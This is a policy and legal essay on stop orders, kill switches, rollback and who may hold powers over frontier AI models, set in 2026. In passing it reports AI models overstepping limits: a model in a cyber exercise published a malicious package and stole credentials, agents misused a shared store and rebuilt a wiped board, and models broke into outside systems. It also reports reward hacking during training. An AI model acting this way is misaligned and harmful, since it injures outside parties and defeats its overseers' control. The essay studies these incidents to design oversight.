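| Evidence | How strong the proof must be, and who may see it |
| Issuer | Who may give the order |
| Scope | Which models, users, uses and places it covers |
| Proportionality | Whether a smaller measure would do, and what harm the stop itself would cause |
| Duration | When the order lapses unless somebody renews it |
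| Review | Who can overturn it, and how quickly |
| Terms for resuming | What the company must show before it restarts |

The evidence for an order, its scope and duration, and the speed of its review affect one another. An official with weak evidence might reasonably halt a test for two days but not withdraw a product indefinitely, and a broad order needs a faster review than a narrow one.

A training run is usually easier to stop than a product. The developer can resume from the latest checkpoint, so the main cost of a pause is idle equipment. If a run uses 100,000 chips that would each rent for $2 an hour, a pause costs about $4.8 million a day, but no customer loses a service. An authority could therefore accept weaker evidence for pausing a run than for shutting down a model that millions of people use.

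The order would have to cover saved copies too, or the company could carry on from a checkpoint at another site. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Perez explains that this covered the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to state in advance when it would use this ability.

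### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The clearest example of a stop order is the US directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, and cited national security without giving details.

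Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality and had no time to find another way. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had only 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

As far as outsiders can tell, the government acted because of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known. Its broadest argument was that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models for having one would halt nearly all new frontier releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

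Anthropic's argument about the standard is strong, even though the company was defending its own product. Officials could answer that they don't have to wait until somebody gets hurt, and that a bypass found within three days might be the first of many. They may also have had intelligence they could not share with the company. But they could have shown it to a judge, and secret intelligence doesn't explain why officials still haven't stated the legal basis. A company can hardly argue that officials exceeded their powers without knowing which powers they used.

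The order was also broader than the problem that prompted it. The bypass concerned the filters on Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic's vetted partners were already using without the cybersecurity filters. A more proportionate order might have required Anthropic to send requests about software flaws to an older model until it had repaired the filters.

The models' return was better designed. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with its new classifier. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged reopening. Anthropic had a specific fault to repair, and testers could check whether it had done so. Publishing the terms on 12 June would have been better still, when customers could not tell whether the models would be gone for a week or a year.

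### How often anybody stops a harmful system

Orders like this are rare. In the October 2026 version of *The Law of Stop*, Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studies what does stop AI systems that are causing harm. He uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether anything could have. Perez settled disagreements using rules he had set beforehand and decided some hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

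In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete, such as when a Californian shopping mall docked its robots within days of a security robot running into a small child.

Of the 241 systems that stopped, private institutions such as the developer withdrew 76, agencies or governments ordered 58 to halt, and courts ordered 41 to halt. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34, and a technical cut-off inside the system stopped the other 32. Orders from agencies and governments ended fewer than one in 20 of all the incidents.

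Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, either the legal authority or the technology to stop it was missing.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
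| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

In cases of deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, there was usually a practical way to intervene but nobody with clear authority to use it, whereas in cases of physical harm there was usually no means of stopping the system. Similarly, authority was what was missing for 87% of the systems that simply produced an output, but for just 14% of agents. The figure for agents rests on only 35 incidents, most of them involving vehicles and robots, but it is the more relevant one for dangerous frontier models. It suggests that a law giving officials the power to stop an agent must also require developers to build in a way to stop it.

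The use of language models to code the incidents limits what the results can show. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, stopped the system. But because most incidents had no stop, even careless coders would often have agreed by chance. Perez reports a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.46. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. The models agreed on whether anyone could have stopped the system in only 60% of incidents.

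Agreement between the models also doesn't prove that an answer is right. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the answer in five. He has no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology. That choice depends heavily on his rule that harm from AI-made content on platforms counts as a legal gap, although nobody can reliably screen such content in advance either. Someone who classed those cases as technical would find far fewer legal gaps.

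The database also undercounts systems that were stopped quietly before they did any harm, because people seldom report them. The true share of dangerous systems that are stopped is therefore probably higher than 20%.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Most of these requirements stop a service or its use but leave the system itself able to run. Under the Californian act, for instance, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Vietnam's law is the clearest about who must act. After a serious incident, developers must repair, suspend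 or recall the system, and officials can also require a suspension or recall.

None of these laws covers every place where someone could stop an agent. Perez lists six such places:

- the model;
- its connections to tools and services;
- the server that runs the agent's program;
- the servers that run the model;
- the chips;
- the power supply.

Different firms often control the model, its tools and the computers it runs on, and stopping one may not stop the others. If the developer prevents the model from answering, instructions it has already issued may still be carried out. If a customer cuts off one tool, the model may try another. Cutting the power can destroy logs that investigators need. None of these steps recalls a message or reverses a payment.

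The attack on Hugging Face involved a seventh place, a shared store of software components that OpenAI's agents used to communicate, although they were supposed to read it but not change it. Closing the store might have broken up the attack while leaving every agent running. An order to stop agents should therefore name the places where the activity must end and the sequence in which to act, and someone should have to confirm that the activity has ended.

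### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Of the seven, only the AI Act contains a power over general-purpose models themselves, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents don't show whether it is complying or when the model may pose a systemic risk (one large enough to affect the whole EU market). The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code.

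Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offers. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

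The Act is fairly clear about the evidence required, who issues an order and the penalty. The Commission can recall a model from the market, but it has no express power to halt a training run or a test of a model that nobody outside the company uses. The Act does require high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez points out that no public authority may press it. The Act doesn't specify what a company must show before it resumes.

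The procedure works better for dangers that develop slowly than for fast ones. Providers of high-risk systems have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American AI law gives anyone the power to halt a running system, and the executive order of June 2026 did not create one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a power on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their AI Kill Switch Act would cover only developers above set levels of computing and revenue, so it would not apply to a small firm with a dangerous model.

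Covered developers would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Perez adds that such an order would have to follow a type of incident defined in the bill.

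The graduated measures are the bill's best feature. With a similar power in June, officials could have suspended one way of asking Fable 5 about code and left the rest of the model running. The bill would also make the developer preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, which investigators would need after a false alarm as much as after a real attack. The bill would not cover the servers, the chips or the power supply, or set the order in which officials apply its measures.

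Perez's October account listed Moran as the only cosponsor and placed the bill before a House subcommittee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Britain's clause and the committee that wants more

British legislators have tried to add emergency powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, supported by 11 MPs and ControlAI. It would have let a minister shut down AI systems, or whole data centres, that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The government would have given as much notice as possible, operators could have gone to the High Court, and a data centre could have reopened only after taking steps to reduce the risk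 and monitor for further incidents. The amendment covers more parts of a stop order than most laws in force, but the government did not endorse it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

The government tabled its own clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) warns that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. A developer could come under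 the law because an energy company used its model. The government introduced the clause so late that Parliament would probably have only one day, 26 October, to examine it.

Powers of inspection would supply the evidence for a stop order but would not themselves stop a model. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further in its November report, *Guardrails for Growth*. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. This regulator, unlike the Commission, could clearly stop a training run.

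Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. It makes sense to separate the political decision about how much risk to accept from technical questions such as how well a model can hack. In an emergency, however, the regulator could not wait for the other two, so ministers would have to set the limits beforehand and the regulator would need its own staff available at any hour to assess alerts. The plan is still a recommendation, which the committee hopes to see in a bill in the next session of Parliament.

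### Objections to kill switches

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. This fairly describes most existing law. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that don't depend on the regulated company's own judgement. One, in South Korea, is imminent harm to people's lives or bodies.

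Better drafting could answer much of the objection. California and New York already require developers to report any incident in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A law on stop orders could use the same definition, although somebody outside the company would have to decide whether an incident fitted it.

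A government could also misuse this power by punishing a company it disliked or pressuring another country. The June directive makes this a plausible worry. Britain's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has warned that American restrictions on AI models show the danger of relying on allies for important technology. Criminals could misuse a switch that works remotely, too, so no one should be able to operate it alone.

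The best reply to opponents of a stop-order law is that the United States stopped two models in June without one. It used export controls, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this an escalation. Refusing to pass a stop-order law therefore leaves the government's power in place without the limits that a law could add, such as published reasons and an expiry date. But this reply works only if the new law also bars the government from using export controls to stop models. Otherwise, the government could use whichever power had fewer safeguards.

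A third objection is that supporters of kill switches wrongly assume that people are safe once the system is off. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5, people who were using it to protect critical software lost access, while attackers kept any tools they already had. An official should compare the danger of leaving a model on with the danger of turning it off, including the software flaws that nobody will find without it.

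A switch can also make a developer overconfident if the developer has never tried to stop everything at once. Drills would help, especially if the developer had to publish how long a complete stop took.

### A false alarm in 200 hospitals

Some systems are dangerous to stop suddenly. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was supposed to prevent. Senate Bill 1047 required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

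Suppose 200 hospitals use one model to check prescriptions and to warn staff when a patient is getting worse. Officials at the authority receive an alarm that copies of the model are trying to break into other networks. They don't know that one hospital's security team is using the model for an authorised test. They could shut the model down everywhere, or cut its connections to outside networks and leave the hospitals' own service running.

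Suppose also that a real attack would cost 200 lives. A full shutdown would prevent all of those deaths, but missed warnings and wrong doses would cause four others on the first day. The narrower order would prevent 90% of the deaths from an attack and cause 0.2 others. The expected deaths on the first day are then:

| Chance that the alarm is real | No order | Narrow order | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
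| 1% | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5% | 10 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 19% | 38 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 100 | 10.2 | 4 |

Doing nothing is best only if officials put the chance that the alarm is real at roughly 0.1% or less. The narrow order is best from there up to about 19%, and the full shutdown is best above that. Officials should therefore issue the narrow order immediately, even on weak evidence, and save the full shutdown for stronger evidence.

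The order should lapse after perhaps 12 hours unless officials can point to new evidence, since a mistaken stop does more harm the longer it lasts. It should also tell officials whom to call. The hospital's security team could clear up the mistake in minutes, but Perez finds that AI laws rely almost entirely on what the regulated company knows and leave out everyone else. If officials wanted to go further, a judge on call could hear the hospitals' objections the same day.

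Once the alarm proves false, the hospitals should get their connections back without making a new case for the model's safety. If officials had shut the whole model down, staff would also need to check the prescriptions and patients it missed while it was off.

Hospitals can reduce the harm in advance by practising without the model. An authority can act much sooner on a frightening alarm when hospitals know how to manage without AI for a day. If practice reduced the deaths caused by a full shutdown from four a day to one, and the narrow order stayed the same, a full shutdown would become the better choice at any chance above 4%.

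## Returning to an earlier version after a failure

A rollback returns a system and what depends on it to an earlier state judged acceptable. Suppose an update makes a hospital's prescription checker miss a dangerous combination of drugs that last month's version caught. The developer could bring back last month's version the same evening, so the hospital would not have to manage without a checker.

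If the developer only stopped the model, the hospitals would have no checker. A recall would make them give up the product. As Perez notes, the EU's AI Act defines recall to include returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the developer deleted the faulty version, no one could study it. A rollback usually begins with a brief stop, and a recall may follow if no earlier version is good enough.

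### What has to go back

The model itself is the easiest part to restore. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then still in training, had begun to earn rewards by fooling the training process. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks to prevent them from recurring. There was little else to restore because Anthropic had not yet released the model.

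Changing the tasks mattered as much as going back to the checkpoint. OpenAI once rebuilt a service that its agents had been misusing and wiped the message board they kept there. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

An agent may also hold passwords, access keys and standing permissions, which stay valid when a company swaps the model. The company has to cancel them and, if an outsider might have copied the passwords, issue new ones rather than restore the old ones. It also has to deal with what the agent remembers. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a developer can always cut an agent's working context back to an earlier point, but can undo only some of the agent's effects on the world. A false instruction that the faulty version saved in long-term memory could also mislead the restored version weeks later. *Always-On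 Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found more research on storing and retrieving it than on recovering from errors.

Other software may also depend on the new version. If a hospital has rewritten its alerts to read the new model's output, they may not work with the old one. People also go on working between the failure and the rollback. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways of reversing an agent's changes to files in *Can You Undo It?*. Restoring a saved copy also erased anything other people had written since. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but the program couldn't resolve overlapping edits. These were small tests on made-up files, but a hospital would have the same problem with prescriptions that doctors wrote after the failure.

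Systems outside the company are the hardest to restore. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring something exactly as it was: somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the person restoring it already has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When OpenAI's models broke into Australian government websites in June, they read non-public data and added files to a server, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). The Australians could delete the files, but OpenAI had no right to go back in and delete them, and nobody could undo the reading of the data.

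Steps that are hard to undo may be common. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they put 115 in the class that is hardest to undo. The labels are only drafts. When one of them reviewed 148 labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he agreed with about half and nearly always made the others stricter.

### What to prepare before a failure

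A rollback requirement would have to apply long before anything went wrong. The developer would keep an earlier version that it had good reason to consider acceptable, along with the filters and software needed to run it, and would retest that version whenever somebody found a new jailbreak. It would also have to keep old versions for longer than it takes to discover failures. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. A company that kept only the last few months of versions might not have had one that predated a fault like that.

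Staff need to practise the switch to the old version and have a time limit for completing it. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 servers, and staff can load the old version onto 50 at a time, taking ten minutes per group. The whole switch would take 200 minutes. To finish within an hour, they would have to load the old version onto 167 servers at a time or keep it ready on spare machines.

OpenAI already has a comparable time limit for pausing work. Fortune (2026) reports that its monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. The closest example Perez describes for rollback is Microsoft's internal standard, which includes instructions for developers to write a rollback plan and state how long a rollback takes to reach every user's system.

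The developer would also preserve the faulty model's weights and logs as evidence. Keeping the weights is risky because someone could steal the dangerous model even after it is no longer in use. The weights should therefore go into more secure storage, with a date set for deciding whether investigators still need them.

Essential services need a fallback that uses no AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider requiring a move to a backup or an earlier version, but either might have the same fault as the current one. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service, such as triaging patients or authorising payments, and to keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. A minimum is sensible because few hospitals could afford to keep enough staff to replace the model completely.

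### The package that Mythos 5 published

Restoring an earlier model would have repaired almost nothing in a case that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5, running without its cybersecurity filters, had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

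Mythos 5 found instructions for the made-up company's programmers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. No such package existed, so the model could publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and at first it needed a phone number to get one. After failing to find money for a phone number, it found a free email provider that didn't require one.

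The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then 15 real systems had run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Mythos 5, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

Reverting to an older Claude would not have taken the package offline. PyPI removed it, but the machines that had already run it still needed cleaning and the stolen credentials still needed replacing. Neither step would have undone the exposure of any data the model had read. These repairs depended on several organisations, which first had to know that something was wrong. Anthropic found the incident only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it notified those affected on 27 July. It also learned from the review that its models had broken into three organisations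 in total, and that the two it could reach had noticed nothing. A rollback plan for an agent should therefore include a record of every outside system the agent touched and a contact for each.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because Mythos 5 had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Its later assessment was harsher. When staff re-ran the model from various points in the record, with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic could run this experiment because it still had the weights and the transcript. If it had deleted them in July, it might have kept the milder explanation.

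### When the earlier version is no better

Anthropic also tested several models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation. But if it withdrew Mythos 5.1 because of its 30% rate, going back to Mythos 5 would probably make things worse.

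OpenAI had a similar problem in September. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't stay reliably within its instructions, so GPT-6 Astra remained its newest flagship. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra the same day. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks unprompted significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Going back two versions might have been safer than going back one. A developer should keep several earlier versions and choose among them according to what went wrong. If none is good enough, it could run the best one with fewer tools or use the fallback.

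A withdrawn model may also have helped to build its successor by writing training examples, grading the successor's answers or writing some of the code. A little post-training can add a lot of ability, so even a small contribution could matter.

How much a developer has to undo depends on when the contribution came. If the successor trained on the examples only in the last three days, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose three days of training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If it trained on them throughout a 60-day run on 100,000 chips, each renting for $2 an hour, repeating the run would cost about $288 million. A developer with no record of which model wrote which examples couldn't tell how much it had to undo.

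A withdrawn model's successor won't necessarily have the same fault. Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no single cause in the training, but this bias had generally become rarer in newer models. An authority should therefore require that the successor be tested for the fault, and pause the successor's use in building further models until the results are in. Withdrawing every descendant automatically would be excessive.

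### Weights that nobody can call back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can restore an earlier version only on its own machines. It can ask the sites that host the weights to remove them, but Perez examined forty laws and standards and found none addressed to those sites. People who have already downloaded the weights can keep running them.

Stolen weights are as hard to recover as published ones, though fewer people may have them. The company can't shut off a stolen model, because the model runs without any connection to the company. The company can only warn likely targets and help them fix the flaws that the model is good at finding.

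Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people have meaningful control over decisions like these only if they can prevent or limit them beforehand. An authority should therefore ask for more proof before a step that is harder to undo. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but would do $10 billion of damage a month if it turned out to be dangerous. A company that hosts the model and withdraws it after a month limits the damage to $10 billion, so release is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below 10%. If the weights were public, the damage might continue for two years, until defences caught up, and reach $240 billion, so the chance would have to be below about 0.4%. Even if publishing the weights tripled the benefit, the limit would rise only to 1.25%.

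Making a step easier to undo would reduce the proof required before taking it. Perez suggests a delay before some of an agent's actions become final. For example, a bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file could stay recoverable. If PyPI had held new packages for a few hours while it scanned them, the 15 systems might never have run the package from Mythos 5.

Supporters of open weights can object that this rule would in effect prohibit releasing them. Hardly any developer could prove that the chance of danger was below 0.4% when strangers could alter the model in ways nobody had tested. The loss would be considerable, because researchers can study open models without asking a company's permission, and users can rely on a model that no government can switch off. The United States in effect switched off Fable 5 for 19 days. Open weights also make one kind of rollback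 easier, because a hospital with its own copy can return to last month's version whether or not the developer still offers it.

The usual reply is that the rule would apply only at the highest capability levels, so most open models could still be released. Even at those levels, the ban need not be permanent. A company could host a model for a year while testers looked for dangers and defenders repaired their systems, then apply to publish it. The regulator that British MPs have proposed could refuse the application before publication, the only time a refusal would work.

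An authority should compare every application to publish a model's weights with the same fixed baseline, and move the baseline only when defences have improved. Supporters of open weights reasonably argue that a new model adds little danger if a similar one is already public, and that an authority should count only the added danger. But if each new model were 5% more dangerous than the last, an authority that always compared a model with its predecessor could approve ten in a row and end up with one 63% more dangerous than the model it started from. With a fixed baseline, some of the most capable models would stay unpublished for years, which seems justified for a model that could help someone make a new pathogen.

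## Which body may hold these powers

A body that can forbid a company from publishing a model's weights, or order it to stop a test, controls some of the most valuable products in the world and could use that power to protect the public or to reward its friends. Whether people should accept its decisions depends on where its powers come from and what limits them.

### Seven tests of legitimacy

A body holds its powers legitimately, in the sense used here, if people who lose by one of its decisions still have good reason to obey it. Anyone can put seven questions to a real or proposed body:

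- Does a law give it this particular power?
- Has it published its criteria, so that a company can tell in advance what it must show?
- Do its staff understand the models well enough to judge the evidence?
- Is it independent of the developers and of party politics?
- Does it give written reasons for its decisions?
- Can the losing side go to a court, soon enough for the appeal to matter?
- Can elected representatives question it and change its rules?

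Independence and answerability conflict, because politicians can bully a body whose leaders they can dismiss at will, while a body that answers to nobody may ignore the public. The usual compromise is for elected representatives to write the rules and set the budget but stay out of individual cases.

The best experts should not make these decisions alone. They can estimate how much a model would help someone attack a power grid, but that estimate doesn't settle how much extra risk the grid's customers should bear so that everyone can have better software. The customers have as much right to a view on that as the experts do. Many of the people who understand frontier models also work for the developers or hope to, which gives them a conflict of interest.

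Winning an election does not by itself entitle a president to these powers. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and very few voters have seen a model's test results. A president has only the powers that the law gives the office. The president also has a personal interest in which AI companies do well, because millions of people ask those companies' models about politics.

### Executive Order 14,409

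President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, the date given in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), though some accounts say 1 June. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers that take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the draft order had suggested a review of up to 90 days before public release, but industry representatives argued that this would slow their products.

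The administration describes all this as cooperation. Trump's order promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. On this account, companies need no permission to release anything, and any that show officials a model early do so by choice.

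The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. It bases this on a sequence of events. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's best models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework and declined to publish it.

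The charge is partly right. The framework was not due until 1 August, so officials can hardly have been applying its finished rules when they asked OpenAI to wait. OpenAI could legally have refused, but that would have been a considerable risk after what had just happened to Anthropic. The government therefore controlled the timing of a release without the legal power to do so. However, one delay of 13 days is weak evidence of a permanent licensing system, and the centre itself accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

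The arrangement meets the competence criterion, at least for cybersecurity, because the NSA knows a great deal about breaking into computers. But the official test covers only cyber abilities, so it would not identify a model unusually good at designing pathogens.

It does badly on most of the other tests. No statute gives officials a general power to approve releases. Outsiders can't check whether officials treat two companies alike, because the test is classified and the framework is unpublished. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. The order also doesn't require officials to give reasons, and one of its clauses says it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Such clauses are standard in executive orders and wouldn't prevent a lawsuit under some other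 law, but a company that has agreed to wait has no refusal to challenge.

Little keeps party politics out of the framework either. The officials designing it had to consult the White House chief of staff. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but a rival party would have no way to find out. Several senators have had to write to the administration for basic information about the framework.

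Yet the same arrangement may be too weak to stop a dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer can decline to take part. Thirty days may also be too short to find the risks.

### What the US Constitution allows

A president who wanted to replace this arrangement with proper licensing would need Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could restrict frontier models in general.

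Mark and Scher consider whether the president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which President Biden invoked for his 2023 order on AI. Nobody had challenged that order in court by the time Trump revoked it. But the act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, such as scarce chips, so it is a poor basis for restricting model weights, which anyone who has them can copy. Mark and Scher accept that emergency law may let a president restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. Such a power would suit an order lasting a few days much better than routine licensing, which would require the emergency to continue indefinitely.

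Free speech is a harder problem. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence for his encryption software, and a federal court agreed that the software was speech. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model's help. They think courts would probably not protect weights, which are instructions to a machine.

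If courts treat models as speech, licensing them is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech occurs. Courts accept such a restraint if the licensing scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government has the burden of justifying a refusal.

That burden conflicts with the main attraction of a permission requirement, which is that the developer has to prove its model is safe. A law could avoid the conflict if judges considered its safety tests content-neutral, because then these safeguards wouldn't apply. Testing whether a model can break into a network seems fairly neutral, but testing whether it will explain how to make a pathogen seems less so, because that test singles out particular information. Congress would be wise to write a law that works even if the government has to prove its case, at least when a company appeals.

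For a rule about content, the government must also show that it has a compelling interest and has restricted no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think preventing biological weapons would qualify. They compare it with a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. But they suspect some judges would find loss of control over AI too abstract.

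Keeping AI research secret would be much harder to defend than licensing models. To forbid publication, the government has to show that publishing would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a court did block a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government had direct evidence of what such a bomb could destroy, which it may lack for AI. It dropped the case after a newspaper published related material.

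Due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property, is less of an obstacle. Courts now uphold most economic regulation if it is rationally related to a legitimate aim. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state what a developer is entitled to and when in development that entitlement begins. A company whose approved model the government withdraws probably has a better claim to a hearing than one waiting for its first approval, because it already has something to lose.

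They are more worried about delay. Before an agency can issue a major rule, White House review can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second review 90 more. That total of 210 to 240 days excludes the time needed to write the rule and to get new reporting forms approved, which alone can take up to 208 days. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. But public comment also lets outsiders catch a badly written or self-serving rule. A better exemption would let an urgent rule take effect immediately and expire after a year unless the agency had collected and answered comments by then.

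### Who decides, and who pays

Amodei wants Congress to create a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. In October his company, Anthropic, pitched lawmakers a narrower bill. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, citing Politico, that under the draft the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The judge could do so only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other part of the government could suspend development, deployment or internal use.

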